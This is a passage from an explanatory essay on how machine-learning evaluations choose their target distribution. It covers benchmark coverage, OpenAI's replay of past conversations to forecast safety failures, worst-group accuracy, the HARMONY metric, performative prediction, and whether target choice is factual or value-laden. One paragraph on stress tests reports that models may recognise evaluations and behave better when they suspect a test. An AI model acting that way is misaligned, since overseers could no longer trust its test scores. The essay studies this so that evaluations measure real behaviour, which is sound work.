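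The choice of sectors excludes unpaid work and private uses, such as questions about one's own health, and gives no extra weight to jobs that matter mainly in other countries. GDPval also leaves out some paid occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 additional tasks that cover 36 of them, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks take an expert a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks, and come with a median of six reference files instead of one. A good GDPval score is therefore weaker evidence about performance on long tasks that draw on many documents.

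The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks across 44 occupations, an average of five each, which is too few to find the worst-served occupation. If each occupation had exactly five tasks and a model had a 50% chance of success on every task, the chance that it would fail all five in at least one occupation would be about 75%, even though it was equally good at all of them.

### A sample of real use

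A developer with many users can take the target distribution from their conversations. OpenAI describes a method for this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Researchers replay past conversations, with privacy protections, and let a new model write the next reply. They measure how often it misbehaves and use that rate to predict the rate after release.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a study of four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any data from its actual use. Their post on the Alignment Forum reports that, among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Few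 of the benchmarks described so far have been tested against the target in this way. But predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting the rate itself.

Rare failures remain hard to rule out. If 1.3 million simulated replies contain no case of some failure, its true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 in a million, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3/n. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 230 cases daily. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* points out that simulating more traffic improves coverage, so developers can use more computing power to become more certain. They would need 300 million replies without a failure to lower the limit to one in 100 million.

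Users in past conversations were also talking to an older model. A more capable successor may attract different requests, and its replies will change what users write next. The method works least well when the model uses tools, because realistic behaviour then depends on files and other outside conditions that a saved conversation does not contain. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot obtain such conversations, because they are private. A regulator or academic would have to trust the company's description of its own target.

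### Tests built around feared failures

According to OpenAI's paper, safety tests before release usually use a mix of artificial, handwritten or real prompts that evaluators across the industry select because they are difficult, adversarial or could lead to severe harm. One purpose is to see what a model does in situations that hardly ever occur in ordinary use.

A test of feared failures doesn't measure how often those situations arise. When OpenAI used a set of challenging prompts as a baseline for its predictions, the baseline got the direction of change right only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Such a test also misses failures that nobody thought of.

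Stress tests are still needed despite the poor forecasts. Suppose one request in ten million seeks help with a serious crime. A sample of 1.3 million conversations will probably contain none, so evaluators have to write such requests themselves. Real usage is the better target for predicting how often common faults occur. But for rare, very harmful failures, evaluators need to know whether the model can be made to produce them, which a stress test measures more directly.

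Another weakness of stress tests is that a model may recognise them. In OpenAI's study, models showed signs of suspecting a test more often in traditional evaluations than in real use, while the rates in simulated conversations were similar to those in real use. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the score describes its behaviour on inputs that look like tests, and the claim about the target fails even if the requests are representative. Similar rates of suspicion remove one reason to expect a difference in behaviour, but they do not prove that there is none.

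### Languages and dialects

A usage sample weights each language or dialect by its share of traffic. Suppose 0.5% of conversations are in one dialect, and a model fails in 20% of those and 2% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 2.09%. If the failure rate in the dialect doubled to 40%, the overall rate would rise only to 2.19%, and a developer who tracked only the overall rate could easily miss the change.

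The same sample could reveal the problem if somebody separated out the conversations in the dialect. There would be 6,500 of them among the 1.3 million, enough to estimate a failure rate of 20% to within about one percentage point. Large usage samples can therefore support a worst-group standard much better than a benchmark with five tasks per group. Somebody still has to label the dialect, and automatic tools for identifying languages may work badly on it.

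Past traffic can also understate the need to serve a dialect. Badly served speakers may leave, as users did in the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, or switch to a standard language to get better answers. The dialect would then nearly vanish from the sample because the model handles it poorly. A developer who wants to serve these speakers would have to collect requests from people who do not use the product, or do not use it in their own dialect.

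### Does the total represent the parts?

Even a carefully chosen set of tasks usually ends in a single score. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, ask whether that score represents a model's performance across the benchmark's subdomains, such as plant and animal biology in a biology test. Instead of using named subjects, they group questions on which the model's predicted probabilities are similar. If subdomain i makes up a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy there is aᵢ, the average is μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ. They then calculate

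pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²) and HARMONY = −(1/log k) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the pᵢ add up to 1 and k is the number of subdomains. A subdomain gets a small pᵢ if it has few questions or if accuracy there is far from the average. HARMONY is 1 when all the pᵢ are equal, and close to 0 when one subdomain dominates. The scale b is 1.4826 times the median distance of the accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02.

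Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models from five families, and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, which usually raised HARMONY. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with initially high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on those with low HARMONY, including PubMedQA, which tests biomedical knowledge. Part of this difference may be because they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, about 24% at a value of 0.5 compared with about 7% at 0.9.

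Whether larger models performed more evenly varied by model family. HARMONY fell with size in Qwen and Llama and rose with size in Gemma and OLMo. In two OLMo models, HARMONY rose during most of pretraining while average accuracy changed only slightly, so average accuracy did not reflect the change in how performance was spread.

HARMONY does not replace worst-group accuracy. The table applies the formula to four invented benchmarks with three subdomains each.

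| Shares of the questions | Accuracies | Average | Lowest | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80%, 82%, 84% | 82% | 80% | 0.98 |
| Equal | 40%, 60%, 80% | 60% | 40% | 0.98 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 82%, 82%, 82% | 82% | 82% | 0.58 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 90%, 50%, 40% | 81% | 40% | 0.02 |

The last row is the case that worries Uzunoğlu and colleagues, and HARMONY detects it. But the first two rows get the same value despite very different gaps, because b grows with the spread of the accuracies. In the third row, every subdomain's accuracy equals the average, yet HARMONY is only 0.58 because the subdomains differ in size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY together with accuracy and see it as a complement to results for each subdomain. Readers need those results to know how badly a model does on its worst subdomain.

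### Starting from the errors

The researchers who built Waterbirds knew which background misled the model because they had put it there. Nobody can label every misleading cue in web-scale training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, the source of the 124 patterns discussed earlier, therefore starts from a model's mistakes to find such cues.

The researchers collected 11,225 questions about images, out of 55,911, that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say that it is raining in a sunny scene. For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept the case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 points. The table shows some of the results, for models from 2025 or earlier.

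| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All the models did worse than chance on the original images, partly because the images were selected from those GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models tend to make some of the same mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test, though they were also selected, using the 30-point rule. A warning about misleading cues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, so how a user phrases the request also affects the result.

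The 194 confirmed cases make up about 0.35% of the questions. The true share may be higher, since GPT-4o did the first screening, but such cases have little effect on average accuracy. The further training mentioned earlier raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on unfamiliar patterns from 35.2% to 78.4% but lowered its overall performance by 14 points. If all errors are equally bad and the cues are this rare, the training does more harm than good. It could be worthwhile where misleading scenes are common or mistakes about them are dangerous.

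### Assumptions about the user

A test can contain the right medical questions and still be designed for the wrong kind of user. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which language models identified 95% of medical conditions from complete, doctor-written descriptions. Members of the public who used the models as assistants identified 34%, no better than people without a model.

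Raman and colleagues write the gap between performance in deployment, R_D, and on the benchmark, R_B, as a sum of contributions from the benchmark's assumptions:

R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Σ Γₐ

They then drop the assumptions one at a time:

| Situation | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete prompt | 95% | |
| Patients write one prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
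| Patients decide for themselves after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

The first two losses, 31 points together, come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions. Benchmark builders can test these by comparing their prompts with real conversations, and correct them by collecting better prompts. The last 30 points come from outcome assumptions, such as the assumption that patients will follow the model's advice. Prompts cannot test that assumption, because it concerns what patients do after they receive the advice. In another study that Raman and colleagues cite, health workers liked notes written with a model's help, but the model did not improve their decisions about which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

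The even split should not be taken as a general rule. Each step's loss depends on the order in which one drops the assumptions. The last 30 points are the loss that remains, so they also include the effect of any other difference between the trial and the earlier tests. Raman and colleagues say that the numbers may not generalise.

Their remedy resembles the validity procedure of Freiesleben and Zezulka, but divides the work between two parties. Benchmark builders fill in a "BenchmarkCard" with facts about the test, such as who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A hospital then marks which of these hold for its patients. With a general-purpose model, this means the benchmark builder doesn't have to foresee every use. The hospital has to supply its part of the target, and may need a trial with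 real patients to do so.

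## Is the choice of target a matter of fact or of values?

When a hospital fills in its part of a benchmark card, some entries describe its patients and can be proved wrong from its records. Others, such as how many missed cases the hospital will accept, look more like decisions. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much of a target is a matter of fact and how much is a decision.

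### The case for a factual target

On the factual view, the right target is the distribution that the model will meet in use. A developer who tests on different data has made a factual mistake, whatever anyone prefers. OpenAI's researchers treated the target this way when they fixed their predictions of a model's misbehaviour before they could see any data from its release. Subbaswamy and colleagues did the same when they compared their estimate for a sepsis model with its accuracy at a second hospital.

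The factual view also makes failures harder to excuse. If a company sold its classifier to hospital C, that hospital is part of the target, whether or not the company cared about it. If targets were only a matter of values, the company could respond to a failure there by saying it had never cared about hospital C.

However, this view assumes that future data does not depend on what developers and users decide, that someone can forecast it, and that knowing it is enough to judge the model.

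### Whom the model will serve

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

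The kind of population a pneumonia model is used on therefore depends partly on where a hospital installs it. An analyst can forecast that about a third of the images will show pneumonia if the model goes to wards like Mount Sinai's, and can check this later. An outside observer, such as an investor, could follow the factual view and forecast the installation too, but the hospital's managers cannot decide where to install the model by predicting what they will decide.

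Forecasting who the patients will be is also hard. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky distinguish two inferences. The model generalises from its training examples to new ones, and a person generalises from the places where the model has worked to the next place. The model's measured accuracy carries over only if the person is right. They argue that where conditions keep changing, nobody can justify the second inference without assuming some of the stability they want to establish.

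They propose giving up the claim of reliability and weighting several prediction methods by their past success. After n rounds, the success rate of this mixture is at most 1.78 · √(ln m / n) below that of the best of the m methods. With four methods and 100 past hospitals, the bound is about 21 percentage points; with 10,000 hospitals, it is about 2. The mixture may still do badly if even the best method does.

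The circularity they describe affects every forecast, including forecasts of tomorrow's weather. It is a reason to be less confident in forecasts about new hospitals, but it does not make them value judgements.

### Predictions that change the population

A weather forecast does not affect the rain, but a medical alarm can affect who falls ill. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. The target distribution then depends on the model. In the notation of *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), the performative risk of a model with parameters θ is

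E[ ℓ(Ŷ, Y) | do(D = 1, Θ = θ) ]

Ŷ is the prediction and Y is the outcome. D = 1 means that people use the system, so the formula gives the expected loss on the data that arise once this particular model is in use.

Suppose 40% of a group of patients would develop sepsis without any warning to their doctors. Doctors treat patients more intensively when a model predicts a higher risk p, so the share who develop sepsis is 0.4 − 0.5p. A model trained on old records predicts 40%, doctors respond, and only 20% develop sepsis. Developers retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts 20%. Doctors then treat patients less intensively, and 30% develop sepsis. Further retraining brings the prediction towards 26.7%, where it matches the share who develop sepsis. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model.

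Retraining does not always converge. If doctors responded so strongly that the share was 0.4 − 1.2p (or zero where that is negative), the prediction would alternate between 40% and 0%. Perdomo and colleagues derive conditions under which retraining converges to a stable point with nearly the lowest possible loss.

In the first case, the stable model predicts exactly what happens. The original model is 20 points too high, but fewer patients develop sepsis under it. A hospital that knew all these numbers would still have to choose between the two populations, and accuracy alone would lead it to the one with more illness. (The example leaves out the side effects of treatment, which could change the choice.)

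The original model also correctly predicts a different quantity, the number of patients who would fall ill without the system. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case D = 0, in which nobody uses the system. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk without treatment, but a test on data from actual use would count a correct prediction of that risk as an error.

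*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that deployment can change the inputs as well as the outcomes, so it can cause both covariate and conditional shift. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review with the same main title as the original paper, describes extensions that cover users who lose trust after inaccurate predictions and generative models trained on their own output. Retraining these models converges if output from earlier models is a small enough share of the training data.

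How a model changes its population is a matter of fact that researchers can study. But because the population depends on the model, "the distribution the model will meet" does not identify a single target. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a speech recogniser that drives away speakers with a minority accent may have excellent average accuracy on the users who remain. Someone could accurately predict which users will remain and still object to this outcome, because the objection is a value judgement.

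### How sure is sure enough?

An old argument in the philosophy of science casts doubt on the last assumption, that knowing the future data is enough to judge a model. Rudner (1953) observes in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas, one of its best-known recent defenders, holds that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error when they decide how much evidence to require.

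The argument applies to worst-group performance. Suppose a hospital requires at least 80% accuracy in every group, and a model is right for 170 of the 200 test patients in the smallest group, or 85%. The lower limit for its true accuracy is about 80.9% at 95% confidence and 79.1% at 99%. The model therefore passes at 95% confidence and fails at 99%, even though the patients and the required accuracy are the same. Testing more patients would bring the two limits closer together, but somebody would still have to choose the confidence level.

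Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. If a scientist accepts that a vaccine contains no live virus, for example, how serious an error would be depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of p has thereby accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p.

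Whether or not Rudner's answer succeeds, Jeffrey's division of labour suits a model that many hospitals may buy. The developer can publish the number of test patients and correct answers for each group, and each hospital can apply its own standard of proof. This works less well for a regulator, who has to approve or refuse the model. The developer must also first decide which groups to count and how many patients to test in each, and those choices determine what the hospitals can find out.

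### Values in the design of tests

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares machine-learning benchmarks with IQ tests and similarly concludes that the choice of target depends on what people want models to do. Psychologists defend IQ tests partly by showing that the scores predict health, education and success at work, which they chose as outcomes because people value them. In the same way, a researcher who wants a model to work outside its training data has to choose which outside environments matter, since no benchmark can cover everything. A benchmark for toxic language, for example, can follow one culture's judgements or try to reflect differences between countries.

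Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li contrast two language benchmarks. SuperGLUE averages eight tasks into a single score, which its paper presents as a measure of progress towards general language understanding. HELM instead covers uses that its creators considered socially important, and its paper explains this choice and lists what is missing. They prefer HELM's approach because it exposes the choice to criticism.

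Their argument concerns which results to seek and does not make the results themselves a matter of values. If a model identifies 71% of toxic comments from one country, people who disagree about how much that country matters can still agree on the 71%. If a company has already promised to serve that country, its engineers can treat the country's inclusion in the target as settled.

Other choices are harder to notice because they are built into the usual scores. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined 200 conference papers on language and vision from 2017 to 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the training distribution and 53 used data from another distribution; some used both. They describe six assumptions behind using a model's accuracy on a test sample to judge how it will affect the place where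 people use it. The table applies these assumptions to the sepsis model.

| Assumption | What the evaluation then leaves out |
|---|---|
| Only consequences matter | Whether patients agreed to the use of their records |
| The context can be ignored | Whether nurses stop responding to frequent alarms |
| Inputs no longer matter once the model has made its prediction | Whether errors are concentrated among older patients |
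| One number can express all benefits and harms | Whether distress and delayed treatment are comparable |
| All errors are equally bad | The difference between a missed case and a false alarm |
| The test data represent actual use | A change in how often doctors order a laboratory test |

According to Hutchinson and colleagues, some robustness evaluations reject the last of the six assumptions but keep the other five. Only the last is straightforwardly about data. A perfect forecast of next year's patients would correct that assumption, but the evaluation would still give missed cases and false alarms equal weight.

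### Four objections to one X-ray model

The definition of a spurious correlation used here does not include the reason researchers do not want a model to rely on it. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by the reasons given in them. Many papers gave more than one reason, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column applies each reason to the X-rays collected by Zech and colleagues, in which a metal token at the edge of the image differed between hospitals.

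| Reason | Papers | Objection to the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | 126 (44%) | It may fail on patients from other hospitals |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | The token has nothing to do with the task |
| Harm | 80 (28%) | Its errors could hurt patients |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | A doctor would not reach a diagnosis this way |

Only 12 papers (4%) relied on the usual statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. The counts come from what researchers wrote to justify their work, so they do not show which reasons are good.

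Zech and colleagues saw token detection in a network they had trained to recognise which hospital system an image came from. Bell and Wang mistakenly attribute it to the separate pneumonia model. The hospital-system network identified over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly, and it did not need the token, since most regions of an image were enough to identify an NIH scan.

There is good evidence that the pneumonia models used such clues too. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two systems combined, but only 0.805 within one system and 0.733 within the other. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

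Zech and colleagues then selected training sets of equal size that differed in how much pneumonia came from each hospital system:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more useful the hospital was as a clue, the better the model did on new images from the same two systems and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the second and third columns was statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

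The **generalisability** objection depends on Indiana being part of the target, because the clue does generalise to new patients at Mount Sinai and the NIH. It still seems the most factual of the four objections, since whether the clue works in Indiana is an empirical question that the table helps to answer. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify which distributions a correlation should generalise to. The results for the original combined model show why they should. Its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but models trained on Mount Sinai or the NIH alone scored only 0.756 and 0.725 there. The differences between the three Indiana scores are within the margin of error, but the combined model's fall gives an Indiana hospital no reason to prefer either of the other two.

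Whether the token is relevant depends on what a hospital wants the model to do, which facts about X-rays cannot settle. If the model is meant to find signs of disease in the lungs, the token is irrelevant by definition. If it is meant to estimate each patient's risk, the hospital is useful evidence, because Mount Sinai's patients were more likely to have pneumonia in these data.

Whether a model works as a doctor does is a factual question. Researchers can find out, for example, whether radiologists use the position of a token. Radiologists do consider a patient's history, which these models never received, so a model restricted to the lungs would not work as a doctor does either. Whether a model should resemble a doctor is a separate question of values, particularly if developers hope it will outperform doctors.

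Doctors can measure much of the harm from a model's misdiagnoses by following up the affected patients, but weighing a missed pneumonia against an unnecessary course of antibiotics requires a value judgment.

Relying on a correlation can be objectionable even if the correlation will persist. Zech and colleagues discuss the link between chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so the correlation might generalise well, but a model that relied on it would be of little use in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a tube. Bell and Wang give an example from online comments. Abuse often targets minority groups, so the correlation between toxicity and words such as "gay" is real and stable, but a model that relies on it will flag innocent comments.

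They also consider an image generator asked for a picture of a nurse. Most nurses are women, and a developer could match that proportion or depart from it to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. The developer can forecast the requests perfectly and still not know which pictures count as correct.

### Do values only fix the purpose?

A defender of the factual view can accept all this and make the weaker claim that values determine what a model is for and that everything else is a matter of fact. For instance, once a hospital has decided to detect pneumonia in emergency patients, whether the model does so is a factual question.

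Much of this is right. Once the purpose is fixed, the chest-tube model serves it poorly, and we can say so without appealing to values again. Freiesleben and Zezulka's validity procedure works this way.

A purpose in the ordinary sense leaves too much open. "Detect pneumonia in emergency patients" does not determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found, whether the model may perform worse for one group than another, or how unlikely a change in the patients has to be before a developer can ignore it. A hospital could write all of this into the purpose, and the modest position would then be true, but only because its first step would now include every value judgement.

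Values also affect the data used to answer the factual part of the question. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues' labelling program counted an image as positive if a radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two systems used stricter labels, which probably explains part of the difference between 34.2% of images labelled positive at Mount Sinai and about 1% elsewhere. The looser rule suits a screening tool that should miss as few cases as possible, while the stricter one suits a tool that recommends treatment. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before there is a correct label to predict.

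People do not always settle their values before they learn the facts, either. The hospital that required 85% accuracy in every group may have had no view on whether to lower the minimum or pay for a better test until it learned that no model could meet that minimum.

Whether a model serves a fully specified purpose is a matter of fact. In practice, people complete the specification as they go, and whoever labels the images or chooses the sample makes some of the decisions.

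### Two meanings of the same weight

Facts and values are especially easy to confuse when a developer gives a group extra weight. Let w_g be the share of group g among future users, e_g the model's error rate in that group, and v_g the harm that an error does there, relative to other groups. The expected harm per user is Σ w_g v_g e_g. Dividing by Σ w_k v_k, which is the same for every model, gives a weighted average error with weights

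q_g = w_g v_g / Σ w_k v_k

Models A and B tied when the small group made up 13.8% of users, or when it stayed at 5% and an error there did 3.04 times as much harm. The formula shows that these are the same threshold:

| Future share of the small group | Harm of an error there | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8% | 1 | 13.8% |
| 10% | 1.44 | 13.8% |
| 5% | 3.04 | 13.8% |

A developer who gives a group a weight of 13.8% in training or testing may expect the group to grow, think that errors in it matter more, or both. The program is the same in each case. Jeffrey defines the expectation from an outcome as the product of how strongly someone believes it will happen and how much they value it. A person who sees only the product cannot recover the two factors.

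The difference matters when new evidence arrives. If the group's share is still 5% after two years, a developer who expected it to grow should reduce the weight, and A becomes the better model. A developer who chose the weight because they believed errors in the small group do more harm has no reason to change it on that evidence, but should reconsider if follow-up shows that those errors do no more harm than errors elsewhere. A third developer might agree that the harm is equal but still give the group priority because it is badly served, and neither finding would refute that priority.

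If the developer publishes only the weight, critics cannot know which evidence to look for, and the developer can switch justifications when challenged. Publishing the forecast share and the harm ratio separately would prevent both problems.

The same ambiguity affects worst-group accuracy, which puts all the weight on one group. That weighting could be a forecast that every future user will belong to that group, or a judgement that errors in other groups do no harm that matters. Few developers believe either, and many would describe the score as a precaution. Jeffrey reports a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald that connects the precaution with the forecast. Under weak conditions, a rule that minimises the greatest risk is also the best rule for someone who holds the least favourable beliefs about the world. Any such precaution therefore has an equivalent forecast, but the developer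 may have no evidence for that forecast.

### What evidence can correct

The remaining choices can be defended or criticised with reasons, so they are not arbitrary. A choice is arbitrary if no reason favours one option over another, as when a programmer decides whether to code pneumonia as 1 or 0. Setting a tolerance of 5 rather than 25 percentage points is a normative choice, and people can argue for or against it. Rudner thought that ignoring such decisions makes science less objective, since scientists then make them haphazardly. He wanted scientists to be precise about which value judgements they were making.

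People can test a value judgement by comparing it with others they make. Suppose a hospital's doctors start treatment whenever the risk of sepsis exceeds 5%. If a missed case is v times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 1/(1 + v), so the 5% threshold implies that v is 19. If the hospital chooses its sepsis model by accuracy, it is treating v as 1. It needs to change the threshold or the way it chooses the model, or explain why the two values of v differ.

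The parts of a robustness claim differ in how far evidence can correct them:

| Part of the claim | Evidence that can correct it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People who will use the model | Sales and admission records | Whom to serve |
| Changes in the data | Records from other years and hospitals | How unlikely a change may be and still count |
| Effect of the model on its users | Comparisons with and without the system | Which resulting population is better |
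| Correct labels | Follow-up and second opinions | How to label borderline cases |
| Accuracy in each group | Fresh test data | How much certainty to require |
| Choice of groups | Tests that reveal where the model fails | Which groups deserve separate attention |
| Weight of each error | Outcomes for the people affected | How to compare different harms |
| Tolerance, and average or worst group | What the best available models achieve | How much loss to accept and who should bear it |

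Every row contains a factual question that a developer can get wrong. A company that defends its target by appealing to its values still has to get the facts in the middle column right. For example, if it claims to test for the patients it wants to serve, admission records can show that its test set contains hardly any of them.

For the last column, Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with differing interests, including developers and intended users, should define the stress tests. In the sepsis case, hospital managers might ask for tests under a smaller laboratory budget, and a patients' group might ask for separate results for people who speak little English. The parties have to settle whose concerns matter more only if the model fails some of these tests, and then they at least know which disagreement to resolve.
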